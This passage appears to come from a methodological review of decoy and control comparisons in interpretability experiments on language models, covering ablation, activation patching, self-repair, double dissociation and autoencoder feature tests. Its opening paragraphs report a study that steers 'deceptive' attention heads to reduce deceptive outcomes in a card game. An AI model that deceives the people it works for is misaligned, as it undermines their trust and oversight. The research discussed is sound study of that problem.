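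A separate experiment partly addresses the problem of wording. Merrill and Srivastava added the average difference between honest and deceptive activations to the selected heads of one model while it wrote new text. The rate of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. Since this rate depends on what the model finally did, a change of wording alone would not lower it.

Another of their controls left the original activations in place and added an average deceptive-minus-honest direction from unrelated examples. In GPT-OSS-20B, this lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 50.6% outside the card game, even though a push towards deception might be expected to raise it. The honest donor lowered it by 77.3%. On a logarithmic scale, the control had nearly half the donor's effect, so much of the donor's effect in this model may come from disturbing these heads in almost any way. The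 control had a much weaker effect in the other models.

#### Donors with the same rule or a different one

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, varied the donor's rule and words separately. The task was to complete three-token patterns in which the third token repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (the ABB rule). Given only two tokens and no examples, Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 1% of the time and the ABB rule 8%.

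Wessel then ran the model on prompts with ten examples of one rule and copied the outputs of 16 selected heads into its run on the prompt without examples. The model followed the ABA rule 56% of the time with an ABA donor and the ABB rule 73% of the time with an ABB donor. The receiving prompt was the same, so a generic disturbance cannot explain why the answer changed with the donor's rule. Patching random heads from outside the circuit gave the ABA answer less than 1% of the time.

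These donors shared the final two tokens with the receiving prompt, so the patch might have copied the answer instead of the rule. Nine of the 16 heads retrieve the answer token, but patching them alone raised ABA accuracy to only 18%.

Wessel also used donors that followed the same rule with entirely different tokens. This test patched only the symbolic induction heads, which seem to apply the rule regardless of the particular tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching these heads into prompts with one example raised ABA accuracy to 83%, whether or not the donor shared tokens with the prompt. Donors with different tokens had 69% of the effect of matching donors in Gemma 2-2B and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. The heads therefore seem to carry the rule in all three models, along with some information about particular tokens in Gemma and Qwen.

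The changed donor in this test was supposed to produce the effect, unlike the changed donors in the two studies of cues and deception. It kept the rule, which was the property under study, but lacked the tokens that could have explained the effect instead.

Wessel also combined the outputs of significant heads into a single vector for each rule and added it to Gemma 2-2B's residual stream. With no examples in the prompt, this raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 86%, compared with 0.5% for random vectors of the same length. Random vectors are a weak control here because they will rarely produce the one correct token. The vector for the opposite rule is a harder test because it should also make the model repeat one of the two tokens, but the wrong one.

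## Whether matched decoys can be justified inside a network

Researchers who use random heads, shuffled perturbations or wrong donors as decoys all make the same inference. They attribute the difference between the target's effect and the decoy's to what the target computed. They rarely state the assumptions behind this inference, so the premises below are a reconstruction.

### The causal argument

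1. The effect of an intervention has two parts, a content effect and an effect of the disturbance itself.
2. The decoy causes the same disturbance as the target but has no content effect.
3. The two parts add up, so subtracting the decoy's effect from the target's leaves the content effect.
4. The researcher did not choose the target for its large effect in the same data.

Let *E* be the true effect of an intervention, *c* its content effect, *b* the effect of the disturbance, and *i* whatever arises from the interaction of the two. For a target T and a decoy D,

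*E*<sub>T</sub> − *E*<sub>D</sub> = (*c*<sub>T</sub> − *c*<sub>D</sub>) + (*b*<sub>T</sub> − *b*<sub>D</sub>) + (*i*<sub>T</sub> − *i*<sub>D</sub>).

The difference equals *c*<sub>T</sub>, the quantity of interest, if *c*<sub>D</sub> is zero, the disturbances are equal and there are no interactions. Choosing the target because its measured effect was large would add a different kind of error, because that measurement would tend to overstate *E*<sub>T</sub>.

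The premises do not require random sampling. If they all hold, one target and one decoy are enough to find the content effect, apart from measurement error, even if the researcher picked both by hand. Random sampling also does not correct the error that results if any premise fails. For example, a thousand randomly drawn decoys that each disturb the network less than the target does will give a precise estimate of the wrong baseline.

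### The statistical argument

Researchers who draw many decoys usually also report a p-value, which needs its own justification. It could refer to either of two null hypotheses:

- **Pool null:** the target is no different from a random draw from this pool.
- **Disturbance null:** matched for disturbance, the target does nothing more.

A target's rank among its decoys doesn't establish whether its damage comes from lost content. Suppose that ablating any head in a pool does 1 unit of damage through disturbance and between 0 and 4 units through lost content. A target with 2 units of content damage may rank in the middle of the pool, even though two thirds of its damage comes from lost content. If damage instead depended only on the length of a head's output vector, a target with a long output would rank first even though ablating it only disturbed the network.

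The researcher's random draws do support a claim about the pool. None of Huang's 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect as the target. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of all such sets do, because a larger share would have produced at least one such set in 1,000 draws more than 95% of the time. Like California's rank among the states, this bound holds without further assumptions but describes only a finite pool. It becomes evidence against the disturbance null if the target and the decoys would be exchangeable under that null.

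Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, explain why the same calculation can deserve different levels of trust. They reserve the term "randomization test" for tests based on something the experimenter physically randomised, and call all others quasi-randomization tests. In one of their examples, a trial removed weekend services from six Australian hospital wards one at a time, in random order. Shuffling the order of the wards gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in patients' length of stay. Shuffling which ward each patient had visited gave a p-value below 0.0001, but nobody had assigned patients to wards at random, and the wards had different specialties. Adjusting for ward also moved the second test's confidence interval from 0.30–0.42 to 0.04–0.19.

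Randomising the right part of an experiment makes many other assumptions unnecessary. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) discusses an experiment in which a woman had to identify the four cups out of eight that had milk poured first. There are 70 possible orders, so if she cannot taste the difference, she has a 1/70 chance of getting them all right. This holds even if she favours certain orders, because the experimenter chose the true order at random. In a decoy experiment, the researcher randomises the decoys but not the target, so any peculiarity of the target can still affect its rank.

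Networks have one real source of symmetry, although none of these studies uses it. The heads in a layer normally start from random values with the same distribution, and the training algorithm treats them alike. Over many training runs, head 9 would therefore behave the same on average as head 3. Suppose a researcher picks the head that attends most strongly to names in a layer of 12, then ranks all 12 heads by their ablation effects on separate data. If attention to names were unrelated to ablation effects, the chosen head would be equally likely to take any rank.

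A rank within one layer is therefore a valid p-value, but only for the hypothesis that the selection criterion is unrelated to the effect. Rejecting that hypothesis does not show why they are related. For example, heads that attend to names might simply write longer vectors. The symmetry also does not extend to heads in different layers.

### Whether content and disturbance are separate

The first premise holds only if an effect divides cleanly into content and disturbance. Kousar and Zia acknowledge that their shuffled decoy matches the size and location of a perturbation but not its direction. If later layers are especially sensitive to the direction in which a block writes, the resulting extra damage is counted as a content effect in the comparison with the decoy.

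Later layers could be sensitive to a direction because they use the information the block writes there, or because they would react strongly to any change along it. If a decoy keeps the direction but takes its strength from a random prompt, most of the damage from the second cause would count as disturbance rather than as a content effect, which may or may not be what the researcher wants. The content effect therefore always depends on what the decoy preserves, and two studies that use different decoys may be measuring different quantities under the same name.

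### Whether a decoy can disturb without removing content

Unlike the placebo in a drug trial, a component used as a decoy is not inert. Training adjusted all the components to reduce the network's errors, so ablating almost any of them could remove useful information. The components also differ greatly in importance, as Huang's five influential heads showed.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports a case in which ablating the decoys lowered performance more than ablating the targets. The study ranked the 324 attention heads of a model trained on gene activity by how well they recovered known regulatory links between genes. Ablating the top-ranked heads did not lower the model's performance score, but ablating 20 random heads lowered it from about 0.704 to 0.697, a small but statistically significant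 drop.

This is good evidence that performance does not depend especially on the "regulatory" heads. But the random heads' effect is not just the harm that any disturbance does, because the top-ranked heads changed the model's logits 23 times as much as an equal number of random heads did and still caused no drop. The random heads probably contained something that the score depends on.

Closer matching can make this problem worse, because a component that resembles the target in every measurable way may do the same job. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output, and four of the eight documented backup heads behave much like them. A researcher looking for a late head with a similar output might well choose one of those backups. Suppose ablating either head does 0.5 units of damage through disturbance, and the lost content adds 1.5 units for the target and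 1.2 for the decoy. Subtracting the decoy's total damage from the target's then gives a content effect of 0.3 instead of 1.5.

Whole circuits can share a function too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits varied with how common the tokens were, and also between repeated searches with the same kind of token. Yet the edges found with one kind of token generally helped with the others, and in the four larger models a core of shared edges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A decoy circuit that does as well as the target may therefore be another version of the same mechanism, in which case the tie is not evidence against the target.

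### Matching away the effect

Epidemiologists use the term overmatching for comparisons that hold constant something the treatment changes. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure will hide its benefit. Researchers make the same mistake in a network experiment when they match decoys on something the proposed mechanism produces. If a head works by activating a particular later layer, and the researcher accepts only decoys that change that layer just as much, the decoys will reproduce part of the effect under study.

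Whether a variable is safe to match on depends on the outcome. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding the heads that take over when others fail. It ranks each remaining head by how much more its ablation matters after the researcher removes a first set of heads. With the three name movers removed, the method identified the eight documented backups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

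To test whether removing any three heads would have worked, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. With these decoys, the average score was only 0.40. Matching on damage ruled out the strength of the intervention as the explanation for the method's success. It would have been pointless if damage had been the outcome, because the target and the decoys would have tied by design.

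A reasonable rule is to match a decoy to the intervention on layer, number of components and size at the point where it enters the network, and not on its downstream effects. This rule has exceptions, because training also determines how large a component's output is. A head may write a long vector because its signal has to outweigh others. A decoy of the same length can then test whether the signal's direction matters, but it will underestimate how much the head as a whole contributes.

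### Self-repair and redundancy

Subtracting the decoy's effect isolates the effect of content only if the rest of the network responds to both interventions in the same way. Self-repair makes this unlikely. Ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference only slightly, because other heads compensate. Gong and colleagues found that ablating them along with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Ablating the name movers alone could easily have no more effect than ablating a set of random heads, even though the name movers normally contribute much to the model's answer.

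Activation patching has the same difficulty. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising and denoising differ by an interaction term, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. For head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers,

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction = 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294.

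Restoring this head's clean output in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.6, but corrupting the head in a clean run lowers it by only 0.3. If a decoy had an effect of 0.3 in both experiments, subtracting it would reduce the head's apparent content effect from 2.6 to 2.3 in the restoration experiment and from 0.3 to zero in the corruption experiment.

The effect of a decoy also depends on whether the target is working. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting all the heads outside the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when they had already corrupted the circuit. A decoy experiment measures disturbance while the target still works, so it may poorly estimate the disturbance caused by ablating the target.

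Researchers have usually described backups as components that switch on after an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them are active all along and normally oppose the component that they later seem to replace. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect. They then varied the strength λ of these neurons' true-or-false signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed). Within this range, the contribution of another component *r* roughly followed a straight line:

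contribution of *r* = own<sub>*r*</sub> + γ<sub>*r*</sub>λ.

The constant own<sub>*r*</sub> is the part that does not depend on the altered neurons. If the slope γ<sub>*r*</sub> is negative, the component normally opposes their signal, and weakening the signal reduces this opposition, which looks like a repair. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit too. They also chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

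On this account, an ordinary ablation does not control the dose, meaning how much it changes the signal. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average may remove its signal on one prompt, weaken it on another and reverse it on a third. A decoy perturbation of the same length as the target's ablation can therefore deliver a very different dose. A random perturbation will usually leave most of the true-or-false signal in place and so trigger little of the apparent repair. Ablating the target triggers much more, so subtracting the decoy's effect leaves the effect of the lost content minus the repair.

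### When patching and ablation disagree

The choice of intervention can change the answer even without any repair. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network that decides by the sign of a score. Each component *i* adds β<sub>*i*</sub>α<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) to the score on input *x*. Patching the component's value from input A into input B changes the score on B by

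β<sub>*i*</sub> × (α<sub>*i*</sub>(A) − α<sub>*i*</sub>(B)),

while ablating the component changes it by −β<sub>*i*</sub>α<sub>*i*</sub>(B). Patching therefore measures the contrast between two inputs, and ablation measures the component's level on one of them. Neither number limits how large the other can be.

Suppose that the score on B is −1 and that each of several components adds 1 to the score on A and −0.5 to the score on B. Patching any one of them raises the score on B by 1.5, to 0.5, which reverses the decision. Ablating one raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, and the decision stays the same. A researcher who patches would call each of these components sufficient to change the decision, while one who ablates would call each of them dispensable.

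A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), compared the two interventions on circuits in a real pretrained model. Their effect sizes differed by at least 0.224 in all five cases, and by 0.852 in one. A perfectly matched decoy would not remove this difference, because the two interventions measure different things. The target and the decoy need the same type of intervention, and the conclusion applies only to that type.

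Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction shrinks when the patch changes the component only slightly, when the two prompts have similar effects on the rest of the network, or when the later layers respond almost linearly. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of heads by noising and denoising had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed by one word. The correlation was 0.51 on the indirect-object task with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Subtraction is therefore easier to defend for small changes between similar prompts. Researchers can also ablate the target and the decoy together and check whether the damage equals the sum of their separate effects.

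### A cap on the effects of decoys

Subtraction is especially doubtful when the decoys change the output a lot, because the network may be so sensitive that almost any intervention would have had an effect. Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, propose rejecting such cases. They wanted to know when a reasoning model could stop after stating an answer, so they briefly silenced units that seemed to keep it reasoning. They measured the stop margin, which is the logit of the token that ends the reasoning minus the highest other logit.

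They compared the targeted units with two random sets, each with the same number of units in every layer. On mathematics problems, they accepted the response as specific to the target only if it met two conditions:

- The stop margin with the target silenced was at least 6 above the margin with either decoy silenced.
- Neither decoy moved the stop margin by more than 0.75 from its normal value.

If the model did not already favour stopping and either condition failed, it continued reasoning. The method reduced reasoning by 2.6% on held-out problems without making any correct answers wrong.

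The cap excludes cases where the model is generally unstable. In the remaining cases, both decoys are within 0.75 of the normal margin, so a lead of 6 over them means that the target raised the margin by at least 5.25. A simple threshold on the target's own effect would have given almost the same result. The cap also restricts the conclusion to moments when random disturbance has little effect on the model. That is acceptable for deciding when to stop, but a study that used a cap to support a causal claim would have to report how many cases it excluded, since the target might do no better than a decoy in those cases.

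### Putting decoys through the same selection

Selecting the target on the same data used to test it can produce a large difference between target and decoys even when the target has no effect. If the measurements for the 144 heads in GPT-2 small contained only independent, normally distributed errors, the five highest would still average almost five standard deviations above the mean for random sets of five.

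Using held-out data, as Huang did, removes this error. But if the search reliably finds components with large outputs, those components still have an advantage over the decoys. Selecting the decoys with the same search addresses this better, and Zhou and Eftekharizadeh both did so by shuffling the labels.

Shuffling the labels also provides a basis for exchangeability, because the researcher randomises the labels and not the components. If the labels are unrelated to the activations and the examples are exchangeable, the true labels are no more likely than the shuffled ones to pick out components with large effects. The p-value is then valid for testing the hypothesis that labels and activations are unrelated. Rejecting this hypothesis adds little, however, because few people doubt that an image model's activations are related to what its images show. The size of the decoys' effect is more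 informative, since it indicates how much damage the search alone can account for.

A search with shuffled labels can find components that share the target's function, as may have happened with Eftekharizadeh's cue directions. A decoy that controls better for selection may therefore carry more of the content it is supposed to lack.

### No component is a fair stand-in for another

A sceptic could accept all these remedies and still reject the comparison. In a drug trial, a patient who received the placebo could have received the drug, but a head that copies names could not have detected repeated words and still been the same head, because a head is defined by its function. Training also fitted each component to all the others, so no component shares the target's place, size and connections while having no function. Matching on more variables doesn't bring researchers closer to such a decoy,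 because the best matches tend to share the target's function.

This objection is correct about exchangeability, and it rules out treating a decoy p-value as the probability that the target has no content effect. But a comparison can be informative even if the decoy and target are not exchangeable. Suppose a mechanic pulls a fuse and the headlights go out. The mechanic then puts it back and pulls another fuse of the same size from the same box. The two fuses are not interchangeable, because they protect different circuits. Still, if the headlights stay on, the mechanic learns that pulling just any fuse from that box does not turn them off.

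The equation for the causal argument shows what such a decoy needs. If effects are additive, the decoy disturbs the network at least as much as the target does, and removing the decoy's content does not help the task, then

*c*<sub>T</sub> ≥ *E*<sub>T</sub> − *E*<sub>D</sub>.

Instead of looking for an exact match, researchers can use a decoy that errs in a known direction, such as a perturbation that is deliberately too large. If the target still does more damage, size is not the explanation, and the difference between the two effects is a lower limit on the target's content effect.

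Removing a decoy's content can help the model, which violates the condition that it should not. Two heads in GPT-2 small push the model towards the wrong name, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting one of them raises the logit difference by 1.25. A decoy set that contains this head will look harmless however much disturbance corrupting it causes, and the target will look better by comparison. Researchers can detect such cases by reporting each decoy's effect along with the average.

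Several imperfect decoys can each exclude one rival explanation. A larger perturbation can show whether size explains the effect, other heads in the same layer can show whether location does, and components found with shuffled labels can show whether the selection procedure does. Testing the rivals separately works only if each would be sufficient to produce the effect by itself. Perturbing a target might do unusual damage because the perturbation is both large and in a sensitive layer, even though a large decoy perturbation elsewhere and a small one in the same layer each do little. At least one decoy should therefore combine all the side effects that the researcher suspects. These comparisons shorten the list of explanations but don't measure the content effect exactly.

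### New prompts

A sound comparison applies to the prompts, components and network that the researchers tested. They can generalise further only along the dimensions they varied. Most studies vary only the prompts, and they often do not report even this variation. Méloux and colleagues note that circuit studies seldom give uncertainty estimates or check whether their results are stable.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variation over inputs. A circuit may change with a new sample of prompts from the same distribution, and they offer a search method that reduces this instability. It may also change when the prompts are rephrased, which they attribute to different templates activating different circuits. A circuit that works well on average may also match the full model badly on individual prompts. They consider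 this mostly harmless, because the worst scores often come from how the measure is defined.

The instability under rephrasing is the most serious for decoy experiments. A thousand prompts built from one template can measure an effect precisely for that template, but they amount to a single observation about templates in general. A dataset that is too mixed causes the opposite problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that existing methods can merge two mechanisms into one circuit if the dataset contains examples of both. A target might then have a larger average effect than its decoys while playing no part in half of the examples.

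However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found with common and rare tokens differed mainly in ways that did not matter for performance. When they tested their method on small networks trained to use two different rules, it detected the difference. Researchers should therefore test whether the old circuit works on a new template before concluding that a result fails to generalise to it.

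### Other components and new networks

A result for some components may not hold for others, even in the same networks. Khemais measured how much the components in small transformers interact. In the first 14 ablations, this measure cleanly separated the cases that the simplified theory described well from those it did not. In 25 further ablations in the same networks, the clean separation disappeared, although a strong rank correlation remained across all 39.

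Claims about a type of component are also harder to justify if that type always occupies the same place. In each stage of MambaVision, all the Mamba blocks come before all the attention blocks. Kousar and Zia point out that any difference between the two types could therefore be due to depth, and that no decoy at the same location can separate the effect of type from the effect of depth.

Claims about how networks of a certain kind work require evidence from separate training runs. Kousar and Zia could not measure variation between runs because the developers released only one trained network of each size. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits by repeatedly searching only five networks, so the circuits are not 75 independent observations. The four models that Ahmad and colleagues studied are more informative in this respect because different developers trained them independently. In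 each model, components whose weights aligned more closely with the altered neurons tended to respond more strongly, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82.

A particular numbered head has no counterpart in a new network, so researchers have to find the target again. They can then test whether the same search, applied to each network, finds components that do more damage than decoys from that network. Each network counts as one observation, just as each patient does when geneticists resample subjects instead of genes. If a search with no merit would be equally likely to pick a target that does more or less damage than the median decoy, then a target that does more damage in all of five independently trained networks gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. This calculation does not require the components within any network to be exchangeable, but the result would still not show that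 the extra damage comes from content.

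## What beating a decoy does not establish

If ablating a target does more damage than ablating its decoys, the target matters more than they do to the measured behaviour. Researchers often want to claim more. Huang arranges causal claims about components on a ladder, from weakest to strongest: a component's activity correlates with something, a researcher can decode information from that activity, intervening on the component has an effect, the component contributes specifically to one task, and it plays a role in a mechanism. Huang places the five heads that beat random and layer-matched heads in GPT-2 small on the middle rung, an effect of intervening. Each higher claim needs its own control.

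### Off-target tasks

An ablation can beat its decoys on one task because it harms everything the network does. To test for this, researchers repeat the ablation on an off-target task, which the target should not affect. General damage should affect this negative control outcome as readily as the main task.

Huang used addition problems with numbers from 1 to 20 as the off-target task. The specificity contrast is the fall in log-probability on the copying task minus the fall on the addition problems. The five selected heads in GPT-2 small had a contrast of 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets of five (*p* = 0.078). Ablating the selected heads lowered log-probability by 0.412 nats on copying, so it must have lowered it by about 0.273 nats on addition, two thirds as much.

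Huang had committed in advance to a larger run with 500 examples per task, and in that run the contrast shrank to 0.056 nats (*p* = 0.274). On DistilGPT2 the contrast was 0.492 nats (*p* = 0.001). The same procedure therefore found heads that clearly beat their decoys in both models, but it produced good evidence of specificity only in DistilGPT2.

Addition is a poor off-target task for GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2 because they solved none of the problems, and an ablation cannot damage an ability that a model lacks. The log-probability of the right answer can still fall, for instance if the ablation makes the model less likely to write a number at all.

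How specific the heads look to copying also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. In GPT-2 small, the ablation lowered the typical probability of the correct word in the copying task from about 44% to 29%, and the typical probability of the correct sum in the addition task from about 0.06% to 0.04%. The heads look almost perfectly specific in percentage points, but much less so in nats. A better off-target task would be one the model performs about as well as copying.

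### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face the same difficulty. Suppose a patient with damage to region X has trouble understanding sentences but recognises faces normally. This single dissociation does not show that region X is specialised for language. Understanding sentences may just be harder than recognising faces, so that damage almost anywhere in the brain would affect it first.

A double dissociation adds a second patient, with damage to region Y and the opposite pattern. Let *d*(X, A) be the damage that lesion X does to task A. The two conditions are

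*d*(X, A) > *d*(Y, A) and *d*(Y, B) > *d*(X, B).

Each inequality compares two lesions on the same task, so it doesn't matter whether one task is harder or uses a different scale. Lesion size alone can't explain the pattern either, because the larger lesion would then do more harm to both tasks.

Researchers can test a network for a double dissociation by finding a target for each of two tasks, ablating each target separately, and measuring performance on both tasks. Each target then serves as a decoy for the other. Huang's experiment has one target and two tasks, so it could reveal only a single dissociation.

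### Circuits that beat their decoys without being specific

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made this comparison on a larger scale. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions, in each of five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

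They then set each circuit to zero and measured the specificity gap, which is the drop in accuracy on a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. They also measured reuse, the average share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The table gives results for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, and for circuits of single neurons. EAP-IG and RelP are fast methods that use gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching.

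| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For most tasks, ablating a circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than ablating a random set matched for size and mix of component types, so these circuits pass the usual decoy test. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage, because the circuits largely consist of the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

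The components that belonged to only one of two circuits were not much more task-specific. Ablating them usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the task their circuit was for. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its components were ablated, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

The random sets may also have been too easy to beat in some models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of the components has about 23. MLP blocks make up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models. A circuit of this size would therefore contain more than 20 of the 26 MLP blocks, leaving too few to form a decoy of the same size and type.

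A small specificity gap is ambiguous because accuracy cannot fall below zero. If ablating either of two circuits removes enough of the network to ruin it, the gap will be close to zero even if one circuit also contains parts that only its own task needs. Ablating smaller sets or measuring log-probability would help to distinguish this case from one where neither circuit has such parts.

Neuron circuits were much more specific, except that ablating the one for indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged. However, few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Li and Subramani point out that shared components need not be a failure of the method, because a network may well use the same operations for many tasks. But a researcher who finds such a component can say only that the task needs it, not that the component is dedicated to it.

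### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Even a perfect double dissociation can mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a processor that engineers understand completely, the one in an early Atari games console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, disabled each one in turn, and checked whether the processor could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

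Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped one or two games when disabled, and some stopped only one. A transistor that stops only Donkey Kong and another that stops only Space Invaders would form a double dissociation with no overlap.

Jonas and Kording call the finding of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and none is specialised for a game. One game may depend on a function at a moment when the others do not. A comparison with random transistors would not expose the mistake. For 89% of transistors, disabling one stops either every game or none, so the supposed Donkey Kong transistor would look unusually specific.

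The problem is the choice of tasks. Each of the three games combines many operations, so a component that matters for only one game need not correspond to any difference a player would notice between them. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor could repeat a single mathematical operation at every step. For a language model, the equivalent is to use tasks that share a suspected operation but differ in everything else. Such tests might show, for example, that a head that seems specific to indirect objects responds to any repeated word.

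Locating the right component also doesn't explain how it works. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* is a thought experiment about a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out the few whose only problem is with their video output and finds that they all have a damaged video card. She has identified the right part, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

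### What a feature means

Researchers often label a sparse autoencoder feature from the text on which it is most active. If a feature is active mainly before a certain word, they may say it represents that word. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested how often interventions support such labels.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used autoencoders trained on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The "concept" assigned to each feature was a particular next token. Enrichment measures how much more often that token comes next when the feature is active:

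enrichment = P(token | feature active) / P(token).

A feature passed if its enrichment was above 4. The researchers tested this criterion on four null features in each of the four layers, and all 16 failed. The null features in each layer were a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates shuffled, the same direction with added noise, and a feature that was almost never active.

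That result provides little information about the features that passed, because the null features were easy to reject. None had an enrichment above 1.2, not even the noisy copies, which were meant to resemble real features. The features they were copied from had enrichments between 137 and 187.

The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features in each layer and subtracted each one's contribution from the residual stream, using text that had played no part in choosing the labels. Let Δ*L*<sub>C</sub> be the increase in prediction loss where the labelled token comes next, and Δ*L*<sub>other</sub> the increase elsewhere. The test statistic is

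*S* = (Δ*L*<sub>C</sub> − Δ*L*<sub>other</sub>) / (standard error of the difference).

Ablation supported the label if *S* exceeded 1.96 and Δ*L*<sub>C</sub> was positive. The other positions in the text served as an off-target outcome. For each target, the researchers chose three decoy features from the same layer, with similar activity but a different label, and tested their effect on the target's token.

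Of the 600 features, 405 had enough data and a suitable decoy. Among those, 45% passed the ablation test, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. Enrichment is therefore evidence of what a feature does, but more than half of the strongly enriched features tested failed.

The 0.5% control rate makes the contrast look slightly larger than it is, because a matched control counted as supported only if a majority of the three decoys passed, whereas each target had to pass only once. Using only the first decoy for each target raises the control rate to 2%. After a first run gave 46% and 7%, the researchers also revised the labels, the ablation and the matching, but the main conclusion stayed the same.

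Labels can also fail simply because the labelled token is too rare in the test text. The researchers excluded 191 features for this reason. For 118 of them, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which had occurred 140 times in a single article but never in the test text.

### When a failed test means something

A feature may fail the ablation test because its label is wrong or because the test cannot detect its effect. Positive controls help distinguish between these explanations. For each feature, the researchers computed the gradient of the labelled token's logit, which is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit fastest. Ablating that direction should harm predictions of the token more than other predictions.

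| Model and layer | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

In layer 8 of Pythia-410M, ablating the gradient direction harmed the labelled token less than other tokens in 93% of cases, so the positive control failed to produce the effect that the test was supposed to find. The detection rate of 0.07 there therefore does not show that the test hardly works. The test even supported ordinary enriched features six times as often as the positive controls. The researchers disregarded the positive controls in both layers of Pythia-410M, which leaves the sensitivity of the test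 there unknown.

In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the positive controls overall and supported 40% of the enriched features. If it would also detect 90% of real effects among those features, then 44% of them (0.40/0.90) would have real effects, and most of the failures would be due to wrong labels rather than a weak test. This assumes that a real feature's effect is as easy to detect as the gradient's, which is optimistic because the researchers chose the gradient for its influence on that token.

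When the researchers instead activated features at positions where they were normally inactive, 65% of the 405 had the expected effect on their token, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. They ran no matched controls for this test, so some of the 65% may be false positives. Even so, failing one test is not good evidence that a feature has no causal role. For example, other parts of the network might compensate when the feature is ablated.

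The same caution applies when a target does no better than its decoys. Suppose that ablating the target costs 0.02 nats more than ablating the decoys, with a standard error of 0.10. The difference is not significant, but the 90% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.18, so the data do not rule out a substantial effect. In an equivalence test, like the one Kousar and Zia used for MambaVision, the researcher chooses a margin δ and has to show that

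|estimate| + 1.645 × (standard error) < δ.

With δ = 0.05, the example fails. If the standard error were 0.01, the left side would be 0.036, and the researcher could conclude that any difference is too small to matter.

An equivalence test keeps a lack of data from being mistaken for a lack of effect, but code that fails to change any activations would pass it, however small the margin. A claim that a target has no special effect is therefore much stronger if the experiment also includes a positive control.

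### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

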